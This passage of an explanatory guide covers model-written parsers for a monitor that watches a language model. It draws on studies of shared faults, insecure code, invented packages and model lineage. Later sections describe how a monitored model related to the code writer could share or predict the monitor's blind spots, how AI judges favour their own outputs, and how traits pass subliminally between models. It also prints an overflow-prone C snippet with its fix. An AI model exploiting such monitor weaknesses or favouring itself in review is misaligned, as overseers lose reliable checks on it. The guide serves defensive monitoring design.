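- Measured the other way, the angle is 6.1415943 and the limit is $\pi + 3$, or 6.1415927. To six digits, both are 6.14159. REALCOMPARE treats them as equal, so the condition is false.

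The oracle used the smaller angle, while versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the larger one. Those versions failed in borderline cases even though the specification allowed their method, so the failures come as much from the oracle as from the programs. The specification needed to either prescribe a direction or avoid the dependence on rounding. In a parser, a timestamp in fractions of a second could cause the same problem, which using a whole number of milliseconds would avoid.

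Knight and Leveson wrote that none of the students' common faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. The new experiment shows that their specification, though carefully revised, contained an ambiguity.

### Was the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues conclude that the shared failures can be traced to a few weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis of the faults only partly supports this. The Rust programs failed only on the circle conditions, and those failures make up 419 of the 429 coincident failures, so the ambiguity about angles can explain at most ten.

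The circle conditions are clearly worded. They test whether three points "cannot all be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius, and they don't mention a circle through all three. None of the eleven admitted Codex programs failed on any of the million inputs, so the wording didn't prevent a correct solution. Ron and colleagues describe most of the remaining faults as errors in the code, such as measuring the distance to a line segment instead of to the whole line.

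They also call these parts of the specification hard, which is a better description. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reached a similar conclusion about the student programs in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). They also found that certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, which explains why programs with unrelated mistakes can fail on the same inputs.

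An ambiguous rule needs new wording, but the circle conditions were merely easy to get wrong and needed a worked example, such as the flat triangle above. It is less clear how much a shared specification contributes to shared faults in general. According to Shape of Code, people often suggest it as a possible cause, but its author knows of no published study on the question.

### What voting gained

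Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did.

| | Single versions | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Without any failure | 56% | 68% |
| Failures at the 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting removed the worst results but could not remove the shared fault. Shared failures could explain the published totals. Sixteen versions failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, and two more failed on those inputs and others. Any group with at least two of these eighteen versions must fail on all 419, and there are 5,406 such groups. Another 46 groups contain the separate pair of versions that failed together on about ten other inputs. That makes 5,452 groups with failures and leaves 11,844 without, exactly the number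 Ron and colleagues report.

The fall in the average depends heavily on the one version with 10,469 failures. With that version included, voting achieved about two thirds of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Without it, single versions average about 173 failures and groups of three about 123, a reduction that is only 29% of the possible gain. Someone who commissions several versions and tests them well enough to discard the worst one already gets much of the benefit of voting.

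The shared fault does less harm if the monitor raises an alarm whenever the versions disagree instead of taking a vote, because an error can then go unnoticed only when all three versions are wrong. At most 816 groups, or 4.7%, have the circle fault in all three versions, compared with the 31% that lose the vote.

### What the numbers leave open

All of these results come from one specification that involves geometry, so they may not apply to a parser, which has little. Each combination of agent, model and language also produced only one program. If one Rust version has the circle fault and another from the same agent doesn't, the difference may be due to the model or to chance. A commissioner needs several versions from each model to measure the effect of changing the model.

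Even a $z$ of 29 doesn't show that the models learned the mistake from the same source, because the baseline ignores differences in difficulty between inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, those differences alone are enough to produce coincident failures. Shape of Code recommends replacing $z$ with an exact binomial test for very rare failures, but switching tests would change the result far too little to matter here.

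The models may have seen solutions to this problem, because the Swedish university KTH uses it as a course exercise. KTH's *Assignment #1* (2022) requires groups of students to implement the program on a platform such as GitHub, with at least one test for each condition. One public solution is *Decide*, a Java version with tests by Mannertorn, Næss and colleagues. It lists Monperrus, who co-authored the 2026 experiment, as a co-adapter of the specification. Such solutions could have made the agents' programs more reliable or led them to share a mistake. There is no evidence that either happened, but someone commissioning a parser for a private message format can't count on the same share of faultless versions.

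A version that passes a million random tests could still fail on up to about three in a million similar inputs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests corresponded to about twenty years of operation, because each test represented an unusual event and such events might occur every ten minutes. But a monitor that receives a thousand messages a second processes a million in under 17 minutes.

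### When a model writes the oracle

Every count so far depends on the oracle. If the oracle has the same fault as a version, the test records that version's wrong answers as correct. In the agents' experiment, 18 of the 48 versions had the circle fault, so an oracle picked at random from the 48 would have had a 37.5% chance of having it too. With a faulty oracle, the test would have passed those 18 versions on all 419 inputs and marked the 30 correct versions as failing together.

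Someone would probably notice if most of 48 versions disagreed with the oracle, but an error might go unnoticed with only two versions and one oracle, all written by models. Using agreement between the versions as the oracle has the same weakness. Knight and Leveson note that people often argue for writing two programs because comparing their outputs saves the work of finding the correct one. They point out that earlier experiments that relied on this comparison could have missed shared errors altogether.

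Their oracle came from an earlier project, whose researchers had written and tested it in Fortran. After it was translated into Pascal, a group at the University of Virginia carried out a structured review of the code. Few commissioners have the resources to do as much, but it is easy to follow the principle that the oracle should not come from the code writers whose work it tests.

### When a model writes the tests

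Even with a perfect oracle, a test can expose a fault only if its input triggers that fault. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how well model-written tests expose faults. They collected 1,840 programming contest problems, with an average of about 37 incorrect human solutions to each, and asked three open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to write tests.

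The detection rate is the share of incorrect solutions that a set of tests exposes. Verifier accuracy is stricter because it counts a problem only if the tests expose every known incorrect solution. When the models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, many of the tests were wrong. The detection rate was often below 60%. With 50 tests per problem on AtCoder, verifier accuracy was 11.3%.

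It rose to 23.4% when the inputs were random and a correct reference solution calculated the outputs, and to 28.0% when simple advice from human solutions was added, such as which boundary values to try. Ma and colleagues then gave a model correct and incorrect human solutions, and had it work out where the incorrect ones went wrong before writing tests. Across their benchmark, this method had a detection rate of 90.6% but a verifier accuracy of only 32.6%, meaning that at least one known faulty program still passed for about two thirds of the problems.

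More random tests did not solve the problem. The detection rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Ma and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula, in which $\bar p$ is the average chance that one test exposes an error and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between tests:

$$\text{limit of the detection rate} \approx 1 - (1 - \bar p)^{1/\bar\rho}.$$

If $\bar p$ is 0.1 and $\bar\rho$ is 0.05, any number of tests is equivalent to at most about 20 independent ones, and the detection rate cannot exceed 88%. In practice, a random generator produces some kinds of input constantly and others almost never. If it always writes a correct length field, even a million messages will not test how the versions handle an incorrect one.

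The evidence that models write tests that miss their own mistakes in particular is suggestive but mixed. Models' solutions passed the models' own tests easily and did much worse on AtCoder's official ones, but weak tests would produce that result whoever wrote the code. The study also found that model-written tests missed far more bugs in human code than in model code. This seems to be evidence against the idea, but the figures leave out any error in model code that no test detects. When solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with many model-generated tests, were run on the site LeetCode, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones were found to have errors. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write better tests, but a commissioner has no reason to assume that a model that misread a rule when writing the code will notice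 the mistake when writing tests.

Testers can avoid much of the difficulty of working out what a parser should return by choosing the result first and building the message from it. They then don't need a second parser to calculate the expected result. For messages such as `5:hello`, a short program can pick the content, write its length in front and record what the parser should return. It can then change the length to 500 and record that the parser should reject the message. A person should still check the program that builds the messages, and at least one example of each rule, against the specification.

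The commissioner can also check the tests by making copies of a working parser, each with one deliberate fault, such as a missing length check, and seeing whether the tests catch every faulty copy. This measures verifier accuracy on a small scale. The faults should include ones that people have found in real parsers of similar formats, since a model asked to invent faults may leave out the ones it tends to make.

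The test writer should work from the specification without seeing the versions. If nearly all the versions fail the same test in the same way, the first thing to check is the test's expected answer.

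## Checking the versions for repeated bugs and insecure patterns

Besides testing the versions, a reviewer can search their code for weaknesses common in model-written programs, such as a missing length check, and see whether every version has the same one.

Most studies of these weaknesses report a vulnerability rate, the share of programs that contain at least one. A commissioner needs to know about recurrence, which is how often the same weakness appears in another program. Suppose one parser doesn't check the length field and another doesn't limit nesting. The vulnerability rate is 100%, but an attacker who sends a message with a false length can exploit only the first. If neither parser checks the length field, the rate is still 100%, but the attacker can exploit both with the same message.

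### Vulnerability rates

In an early test, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the output of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), which cites that test, compared over 500,000 Python and Java samples from human programmers and three models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk vulnerabilities, such as passwords written into the program. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that models' functions had about half the lines and half the branching of human ones. Every check in a parser is a branch, so some of the missing branches may be checks.

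Newer models write working code far more reliably than secure code. *BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) gave models 392 tasks in writing server code for web applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of them right, and on average the researchers could attack about half of each model's correct programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 186 feature requests that human programmers had originally met with vulnerable code. A coding agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions in 57% of cases but secure ones in only 11.8%. In April 2026, the top security score on the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, run by the security company Endor Labs, was 24.0%, from an agent that scored 84.9% for working code.

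These figures depend heavily on the tasks. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), the models' average vulnerability rate was 13.2% on one benchmark and 37.0% on another. Such figures can't predict the rate for a particular parser, and they don't measure how often two programs share a weakness.

### How often one model repeats a weakness

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, measured recurrence directly. They had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, write 1,050 programs, nearly all of them web applications. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, then searched the code for weaknesses without running it. The study recorded each finding as a pair made up of a feature and a weakness, such as a login page that uses predictable random numbers. For a group of programs, it defines

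$$\text{recurrence} = \frac{\text{pairs found in more than one program}}{\text{pairs found in at least one program}}.$$

When a model wrote five programs for the same task from differently worded requests, recurrence ranged from 12% for xAI's Grok to 36% for Cursor's Composer. Most pairs therefore appeared in only one of the five programs. Among programs of the same type, such as online shops, recurrence ranged from 28% to 46%. Between 42% and 59% of the pairs found in one type also appeared in at least one other type.

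Kordonsky and colleagues conclude from the last result that many weaknesses are general habits of a model. But the groups differ in size, and a weakness has more chances to recur in a larger group. A weakness with a one-in-ten chance of appearing in each program would have an expected recurrence of about 20% in groups of five and 79% in groups of 25. It would almost certainly appear at least once among 100 other programs. The scores could therefore rise in this order even if the type of application made no difference.

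Their prediction test is more convincing. For each model, they tabulated which weaknesses tended to accompany each feature, then used the table to predict weaknesses in new applications from visible features alone. At least one prediction matched a CodeQL finding in 69.4% of the applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. A few weaknesses evidently recur often enough to be predictable, though most do not recur within a group of five. A hostile sender who knows which model wrote a parser could have that model write many more and look for shared faults.

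### How often different models share a weakness

Kordonsky and colleagues also tried to predict each model's weaknesses with another model's table. This lowered the share of Semgrep findings they predicted by 16.4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.36. They treat the drop as evidence that each model has its own profile. But another model's table still predicted about three quarters as much as the model's own, so the models also had much in common.

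These results may not carry over to parsers, because many findings were about websites that didn't limit the number of requests, a flaw with no close equivalent in a parser. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine.

A much smaller study also found considerable overlap. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to write the same three office scripts. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 kinds of weakness. Nine appeared in code from all three models, and 14 in code from at least two. But it could list at most five weaknesses per script and listed five every time, so the study can't show which model's code had more. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) analysed 331,000 C programs written by nine older models. At least 62.07% were vulnerable,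 and the models made similar errors "with slight variations".

Other work emphasises differences between models' bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 faulty programs from seven models in four compiled languages and found that error types varied strongly with both model and language. But those programs had failed to compile or stopped with an error, so a commissioner would probably have rejected them. Two models can also share their most common bugs even if their overall mixtures of bugs differ.

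Shared training data is a likely reason for the overlap, and *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) calls it the most plausible one. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) provides some evidence that models reproduce bugs from existing code. When seven older models completed code in places where programmers had previously made mistakes, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. An existing parser for a public format may therefore share a bug with a model-written version, even if nobody showed the model that parser's code during the project.

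### Invented package names

Models sometimes tell the user to install a package (a ready-made library from a public registry) that doesn't exist. These invented names are useful for measuring repetition because two models are unlikely to invent the same one by chance. They are also a security risk, since an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install the package.

In a 2025 study of sixteen models, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct package names the models made up were each invented by only one model. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five newer models, using almost 200,000 answers to requests for Python and JavaScript code. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Of the 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 (4.6%) appeared in all five models' answers.

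The 104 shared names were also the most frequent, accounting for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Counting distinct names understates this overlap because it gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared fifty times. Counts of distinct bugs can understate the overlap between parsers for the same reason.

Individual models also repeated invented names. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 605 distinct invented names in 1,098 mentions, an average of 1.8 mentions each. Churilov sent each request to a model only once, so these repetitions occurred across different requests and do not show how often a model would invent the same name if given the same request again.

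For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of shared names by the number of distinct names from either model. The average was 0.219. The highest value, 0.342, was for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, a Chinese and an American model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic, had one of the lowest, at 0.176. Churilov could not tell whether DeepSeek and GPT overlapped because they shared training data or because they had learned similar naming patterns. Either way, choosing models from different countries did not guarantee different mistakes.

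The method used to check for errors can also create false overlap. An earlier version of the paper listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of those entries were correct code for real packages.

### Weaknesses to look for in a parser

There appears to be no published study of which bugs recur in parsers written by models. The closest work is *3DGen*, in which AI agents described 20 Internet formats and EverParse generated the parsers, so we can learn little from it about the mistakes a model makes when it writes the parsing code itself. The rest of this section therefore uses evidence from other kinds of program.

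One relevant weakness is integer overflow, where a calculation gives a number too large for the space reserved for it. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested seven models on 500 security-related tasks each. When the models wrote C code that reserved memory for a list, all seven often multiplied the number of items by the size of each without checking for overflow.

A parser can contain the same mistake. Suppose a message starts with a four-byte count, followed by that many eight-byte records. In the code below, `buf` holds the message.

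```c
uint32_t count = read_u32(buf);
uint32_t size = count * 8;
uint8_t *records = malloc(size);
for (size_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
    memcpy(records + 8 * i, buf + 4 + 8 * i, 8);
```

A 32-bit number starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295. If the sender sets the count to 536,870,913, the size should be 4,294,967,304, but the program calculates 8. It reserves space for one record, then writes the second record past the end of that space. The code also never compares the count with the length of the message, so a count of 2 makes it read past the end of a message that contains one record.

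The corrected version uses `len`, the number of bytes that actually arrived, and a limit of 1,000 records from the specification.

```c
if (len < 4) return REJECT;
uint32_t count = read_u32(buf);
if (count < 1 || count > 1000) return REJECT;
size_t size = (size_t)count * 8;
if (len - 4 != size) return REJECT;
uint8_t *records = malloc(size);
if (records == NULL) return NO_MEMORY;
memcpy(records, buf + 4, size);
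```

Blain and Noiseux report vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the programs and describe 1,055 findings as formally proven, but the true frequency is uncertain. For overflows, the proof shows only that some 32-bit value would make the multiplication overflow. A sender might not be able to supply that value, because an earlier line might reject it, and many modern computers would do the multiplication in 64 bits, where it would not overflow. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the checking tool. They did confirm four memory errors by running the programs, so the weakness is real.

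Other parser weaknesses need different test inputs, and a memory-safe language, which prevents access outside a buffer, helps with only some of them.

| Weakness | Input that exposes it | What happens in a memory-safe language |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked length | A length greater than the bytes available | The program stops with an error or returns too few bytes |
| Integer overflow | A count that makes the calculated size too large | Python integers can grow, but Java's wrap around, as do Rust's in ordinary release builds |
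| Unbounded recursion | 100,000 opening brackets | The program may still crash |
| Quadratic running time | Messages that double in length | No improvement |
| Silent acceptance | A message that breaks exactly one rule | No improvement |
| Shared library | Any input that triggers a bug in the library | No improvement if the bug is in the library's logic |

Unbounded recursion occurs when a function calls itself for each level of nesting without a limit. Every unfinished call takes up memory, so a message of only 100 kilobytes can exhaust the space available. With quadratic running time, a message twice as long takes four times as long to process. For example, if a one-megabyte message arrives in 100-byte pieces and the parser copies everything received so far each time, it will copy about five gigabytes in total. A sender could use such messages to make the monitor fall behind.

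### What a memory-safe language changes

If all the versions are in memory-safe languages and don't use unsafe code or call C libraries, a false length can't make any of them overwrite the monitor's memory. That is a greater benefit than diversity between C versions can offer, because it removes the whole class of error from every version. But a sender can still make a version stop with an error. If every version stops on the same message and the monitor doesn't restart them, the monitor records nothing more.

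Any version in C should run as a separate process with as few permissions as possible. If all the versions share one process, a memory error in the C version could let the sender change the results of the others. The monitor could then be less safe than it would be with only the memory-safe versions.

Using Rust may also increase the risk of invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that a small DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 44.8% of the packages it named for Rust, compared with 12.6% for Python. Larger models did better, and a parser for a simple format needs no outside packages, so forbidding outside packages is a better response than avoiding Rust.

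### Whether security instructions help

The simplest countermeasure is to tell each model to write secure code. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B on 424 Python tasks likely to elicit insecure code. It compared a structured prompt that didn't mention security with three that did. The strictest included a warning that the code might receive malicious input.

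With the strictest prompt, the share of GPT-4o's programs with at least one reported weakness fell from 76.3% to 72.0%. The severity of the findings changed more, with high-severity findings falling from 20.8% to 13.6% of the total and low-severity ones rising from 32.0% to 43.5%. Weaknesses that involve running text as code, as Python's `eval` does, fell from 10.1% of findings to 4.1%. Weaknesses in how programs issue commands to the operating system rose from 43.9% to 49.7%.

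Urmi and colleagues conclude that the instructions mostly redistributed the risk. Part of the effect may come from the scanner, Bandit. GPT-4o sometimes replaced a dangerous way of running commands with a safer one that Bandit may still report at low severity, so the code could be safer even though the number of findings hardly changed. For Llama, the share of programs with a weakness fell from 75.0% to 65.0%, but the number of tasks with no usable code rose from 51 to 150, so the two percentages cover different tasks.

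Security instructions also led GPT-4o to depart from the request more often. In a sample of 15 tasks, it replaced or removed an explicitly required construct in three tasks without security instructions and in nine or ten with them. The changes were often improvements for those tasks, but in a parser, a restriction that isn't in the specification could make one version reject valid messages.

Blain and Noiseux found little benefit either. In their security prompt, they specifically told the models to guard against integer overflow, but the average vulnerability rate fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and the memory-allocation results hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues report that adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-3.5, asked for a secure version of a program with an integer overflow, added a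 check that the input was a number but left the overflow in place.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), by contrast, found that nearly every measure it tested reduced vulnerabilities to some degree. Asking for production-ready code and using a harness with added security measures helped most. Such instructions are easy to add and worth including, but a commissioner should not count on them to remove a weakness. A limit such as 1,000 records should be in the specification, so that a test can check whether each version enforces it.

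### How to check a set of versions

1. Compare the dependencies before running any code. List every package that each version installs, including those that its packages install in turn, and confirm that each is the intended one. An invented name may since have become a real and malicious package. Churilov found that 25 of the invented names were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The list should also include standard functions that convert text to numbers, because Python's `int` caused the same fault in three HTTP servers. No two versions should call the same parsing library.

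2. Run at least two static analysers, but do not treat a clean result as proof of safety. CodeQL found none of the 90 overflow and other weaknesses that Blain and Noiseux regarded as proven, although that result depends on their definition. Urmi and colleagues read programs that had passed both of their scanners and found deep recursion, infinite loops and excessive use of memory. A general scanner also doesn't know the specification. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), the most common type of bug was misinterpretation of the request, at 20.77%. A reviewer should therefore trace every length and count from the message to the places where the code uses it.

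A model can help with this review. Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 vulnerable programs that the models themselves had written, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have had a perfect score.

3. Fuzz each version, which means running it automatically on huge numbers of altered messages. For C code, AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that stops the program at many memory errors, makes those errors visible. Limits on time and memory expose slow parsing and excessive allocation. Whenever an input breaks one version, run it on all the others, since the fuzzer may not have found it for them.

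A fuzzer that looks for crashes will miss a parser that accepts an invalid message without crashing, and comparing the versions won't reveal the bug if they all accept the message. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) addresses this problem by having a language model extract the format from a published standard. Its tool then generates valid and invalid packets and checks whether existing parsers accept the valid ones and reject the others. Someone still has to check the extracted format against the standard.

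4. Group the findings by root cause. One missing length check may produce a scanner warning, several crashes and a wrong result, which together are one weakness. Conversely, two warnings with the same label may have different causes. Trace each finding to the line that needs to change and describe the mistake in a way that doesn't depend on the language, such as "trusts the count before comparing it with the message length". Then make a table with one row for each cause and one column for each version.

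If a row has marks in every column, the fault must be fixed in every version, but fixing it does not make the versions' remaining faults any more independent. The commissioner should add the case to the specification and the tests, then look for related mistakes. For example, if every version uses a count without checking it, they may all do the same with an offset, the number that gives a field's position in the message.

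## Choosing the code writer when the monitored system is also a language model

Even parser versions that fail independently of each other may share faults with the system they monitor. If that system is a language model, it may be very similar to the code writer. A company that monitors its own model may well use that model to write the parser, because it is available and good at programming. The parser would then have to catch errors in messages from the model that wrote it.

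How much two models have in common depends on their lineage, meaning what each inherits from earlier training. This includes its starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data and any outputs of other models in that data. Roughly from the closest relation to the most distant, the code writer and the monitored model may have in common:

1. The same weights. They are one model, perhaps with different instructions or under different product names.
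2. The same base model, trained differently. A base model has learned from a large body of text but has not yet had its final training, which might specialise one copy in programming and another in conversation.
3. Another model's outputs. One of the two learned from text that the other wrote, or both learned from a third model.
4. The same developer's data. They started from different weights, but the company reused its private collections of text, code and human feedback.
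5. Only public data. Different companies trained them separately, but both learned from the same websites and open-source code.

A pair can fit several of these descriptions. Two models from one company often share private data, and one may also have learned from the other's outputs.

### How to establish a model's lineage

A model from a different company may still share the monitored system's lineage. In the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues analysed, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. By comparison, two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of their shared errors.

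The names of coding agents can be misleading too. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the Gemini agent ran Google's Gemini models and some of the OpenCode runs used Google's Gemma, so two different agents could use models from the same developer. Ron and colleagues list overlapping lineages among the factors that might have affected their results.

The developer's documentation is the first place to look for shared lineage. Kim and colleagues could find the underlying architecture of the open models in their largest dataset, but could not consistently find it for the other models, many of which are proprietary. Even careful documentation may omit training on another model's outputs, since a developer that collects text from the web may not know which model wrote it. A commissioner can still ask the developer which base model it used and whether it deliberately trained on another model's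 answers.

If both models' weights are available, a statistical test can show whether they started from the same random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights and internal activity and calculates how likely their similarity would be if they had started independently. The test identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models, and it still worked when one model had been trained much further. However, a model that started from its own random weights would count as independent of another model even if it had learned from that model's outputs.

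Another test needs only the models' answers, so it also works for models available only as an online service. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) check whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. They tried this on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters. When the test identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that two models are related, but a negative result is weaker evidence that they are not.

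A commissioner can also run a simpler check, based on Kim and colleagues' method, by giving both models the same few thousand multiple-choice questions and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Capable models agree fairly often anyway, so the commissioner needs to compare the result with results from pairs of similar ability that are probably unrelated. A figure close to 100% is a good reason to choose another code writer, whatever the explanation.

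### When the sender and the parser misread the same rule

The first problem with choosing a code writer closely related to the monitored model is that both may misunderstand the format in the same way. The parser can then let malformed data through, whether the monitored model writes its messages directly or wrote the program that formats them.

Suppose each message contains a type, the length of its content, the content and a checksum, a number that helps the receiver detect damage. Type 1 is an action and type 2 is a status report. The specification defines the checksum as "the sum of the bytes in the message". Its author meant all the bytes before the checksum, but a reader might add up only the content.

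The monitored model sends an action with the content 10, 20, 30. The checksum should be 1 + 3 + 10 + 20 + 30 = 64, but the model adds only the last three numbers and sends 60.

| Message | Parser with the same misreading | Correct parser |
|---|---|---|
| As sent: 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, **60** | Accepts an action | Rejects it, because it expects 64 |
| After a fault changes the type: 2, 3, 10, 20, 30, **60** | Accepts a status report | Rejects it, because it expects 65 |
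| Test message built by hand: 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, **64** | Rejects it, because it expects 60 | Accepts an action |

In the second row, the monitor records an action as a status report. If both sides had followed the intended rule, the checksum would have been 64, the parser would have calculated 65, and the monitor would have raised an alarm.

A trial with the monitored model's own traffic reveals a misreading of the rule if only one side makes it, because the parser rejects the first message and someone investigates. If both sides misread the rule, every message passes and the trial misses the mistake. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of making this mistake. If they read the rule independently, only one gets it wrong in 18% of cases, which the trial reveals, and both get it wrong in 1%, which it misses. If they always read the rule alike, both get it wrong in 10% of cases, and the trial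 misses them all.

The hand-built message in the last row exposes the mistake because its checksum doesn't come from either model. A parser's tests should therefore include messages built from the specification by a person or by a program unrelated to the monitored model, not only traffic recorded from that model.

### How often models share errors

None of these studies tested a sender and a parser together, so the risk of a shared misreading is inferred from their findings on shared errors. In a similar case from the experiment by Ron and colleagues, versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro settled on a reading of the angle rule that differed from the oracle's. The broader evidence of shared errors comes from multiple-choice questions.

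In the data from 349 open models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Shared lineage and accuracy both seem to affect this agreement, but their relative importance depends on the models compared. In Kim and colleagues' other multiple-choice dataset, the estimates imply about 13.5 percentage points more agreement when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, far more than a shared developer added. Among the 349 open models, the same increase in accuracy added only five points, less than a shared developer or a shared architecture did.

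*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by being right:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

The expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If it is 0.4 and the observed agreement is 0.7, $\kappa$ is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

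Among 130 models, $\kappa$ rose with ability. The researchers compared each model only with models from other developers, to exclude the effects of shared training. Some of these effects may remain, since models from different companies can learn from the same third model's outputs.

In code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. On edge cases, $Z$ was 1.47 higher for two programs by GPT-OSS, one of the strongest models, than for a GPT-OSS program paired with another model's. That difference was nearly twice the average. So a strong monitored model is a poor choice to write its own parser, whichever trend holds for newer models.

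### Whether a related model could predict the parser

An operator may keep the monitor's software secret so that the monitored model cannot adapt its messages to the parser. Secrecy offers less protection if the monitored model would have written much the same parser itself.

Some evidence suggests that it might. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, programs from one model resembled each other more than programs from different models did. The degree of similarity varied by model, with an average score of 0.88 for programs by Gemma 3 and 0.67 for programs by Qwen2.5. Kordonsky and colleagues could predict some weaknesses in a model's applications from the applications' visible features.

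However, much of the similarity was in surface wording, and none of these studies asked a model to predict a program it had not seen. A related model could plausibly guess the general design, but nobody has shown how accurately.

The safest course is to choose a parser that would still work if its design were public, and to treat secrecy as extra protection. To add that protection, the operator can list several suitable parsing methods and pick one at random for each version. A related model might guess the list but could not infer the choice from its own habits. The operator should also keep the parser's code, the prompts and the hidden tests away from the monitored model. If that model also works as a coding agent in the same company, the operator should block its access to the monitor's files and keep them out of its later training data.

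### Models that review related models

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of people or other models, and self-preference as a tendency to favour its own outputs. A model can have one without the other. A monitored model that never sees the parser's code can only try to predict it, and self-recognition doesn't help with that. Self-preference matters when the commissioner asks a model to review the versions.

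A model's preference for its own answers is sometimes justified. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), stronger models favour their own answers more, but often because those answers are better. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced the unjustified preference.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem if it is similar to the model it reviews. *Great Models Think Alike* reports a test in which nine models judged 39 models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The link was weaker after allowing for accuracy,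 with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen even if the judge does not favor familiar text, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. In the checksum example, a reviewer with the same misreading would find nothing wrong with the parser. A model that reviews the code should therefore be unrelated to both the code writer and the monitored model, and its approval should not replace the hand-built tests.

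### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The third concern is that both models may share an undesirable disposition. The operator monitors a model partly because nobody can be sure how it will behave. If the code writer is closely related to the monitored model, the monitor depends on a model that raises the same doubt.

A language model can acquire a trait from another model by training on its output, even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a strong preference for a particular animal and had it write data that never mentioned animals, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on this data then tended to favour the same animal. The effect did not appear when the two models started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues suggested that when both start from the same weights,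 learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Later work found weaker effects between less closely related models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences from teachers that favoured an animal. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how often a student became more likely to name the animal than every control, and the median increase in probability in those cases. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, a small open model.

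| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
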